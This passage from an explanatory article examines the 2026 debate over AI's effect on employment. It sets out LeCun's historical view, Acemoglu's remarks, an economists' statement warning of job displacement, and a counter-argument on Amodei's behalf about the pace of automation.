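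Acemoglu had also spoken about Amodei in Toronto on 18 April, the day of LeCun's first post. He said that widespread automation won't come in the next few years, contrary to what Amodei and Altman had predicted, and Hemmadi (2026) quotes him calling this "good news if you want to actually do regulation". Acemoglu was disputing the period of one to five years, which LeCun never does in his April posts. He therefore supports LeCun's verdict on Amodei with a more specific argument than LeCun gave.

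Economists as a group were less reassuring than LeCun's advice implied. Twelve days before his post, The Star published *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). Brynjolfsson, whom LeCun named, co-authored the Stanford study that found falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. On 13 July, he and three other economists released a short statement with more than 200 signatures, announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). According to the statement, as quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), AI could bring an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in a far shorter time, with risks that include "large-scale job displacement".

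The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* reports that Acemoglu and LeCun both signed. The co-directors of the MIT Stone Center, who include Acemoglu and Autor, signed, according to the center's *We Must Act Now* (2026). LeCun and at least three of the five economists he had recommended in April were now warning about AI and jobs.

Having signed the statement, LeCun can no longer dismiss the possibility of faster change as something only people ignorant of economics believe. That speed is half of what the Axios column had said would be different this time. But Silicon Canals points out that the statement doesn't forecast net employment or give a timetable. Everything in it "may" or "could" happen, and large-scale displacement isn't the same as long-term unemployment. LeCun could also say that a larger and faster revolution differs from earlier ones in degree and not in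 kind.

Acemoglu's position had shifted somewhat by then. The Next Web reports that he still doubted AI would move as fast as its promoters claim. But he told the New York Times that if AI did to office work what robots had done to factories, only faster, it "would be really disruptive, really costly for people's livelihoods".

### A reply on Amodei's behalf

Amodei can accept the history, because the record of earlier machines is little help in predicting AI's effect on jobs if AI is the general substitute for labour that his January essay describes. LeCun's statement that AI is "just another technological revolution" assumes the point that Amodei disputes. Some economists side with Amodei on this point. Anton Korinek, who has since taken leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, argues in Fortune (2026) that if the effort to build AGI succeeds, "we are not looking at another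 Industrial Revolution".

The forecast's five-year limit also helps Amodei's case. Lichtenberg recalls that cash machines sharply reduced the number of bank tellers, but over two decades, which gave many tellers time to retire or move on. The same loss in three years would put them all on the labour market at once. Jamie Dimon, who shares LeCun's view of history, conceded something similar in May, when he said that economies are good at recreating jobs and that life gets better, but "Not always if that town loses a factory". Amodei worries, in effect, that this will happen in many towns and several professions at the same time.

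LeCun's answer to this comes from his remarks to Axios, not his April posts. He said that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning" and that the present approach won't reach human-level AI "for quite a while". If he is right, AI will remain one more set of tools, people will keep the abilities that new jobs need, and the history still applies. But he was judging the models of spring 2026, and his argument gets weaker as they improve. He had also told everyone to ignore AI scientists' arguments about jobs, which would include this one.
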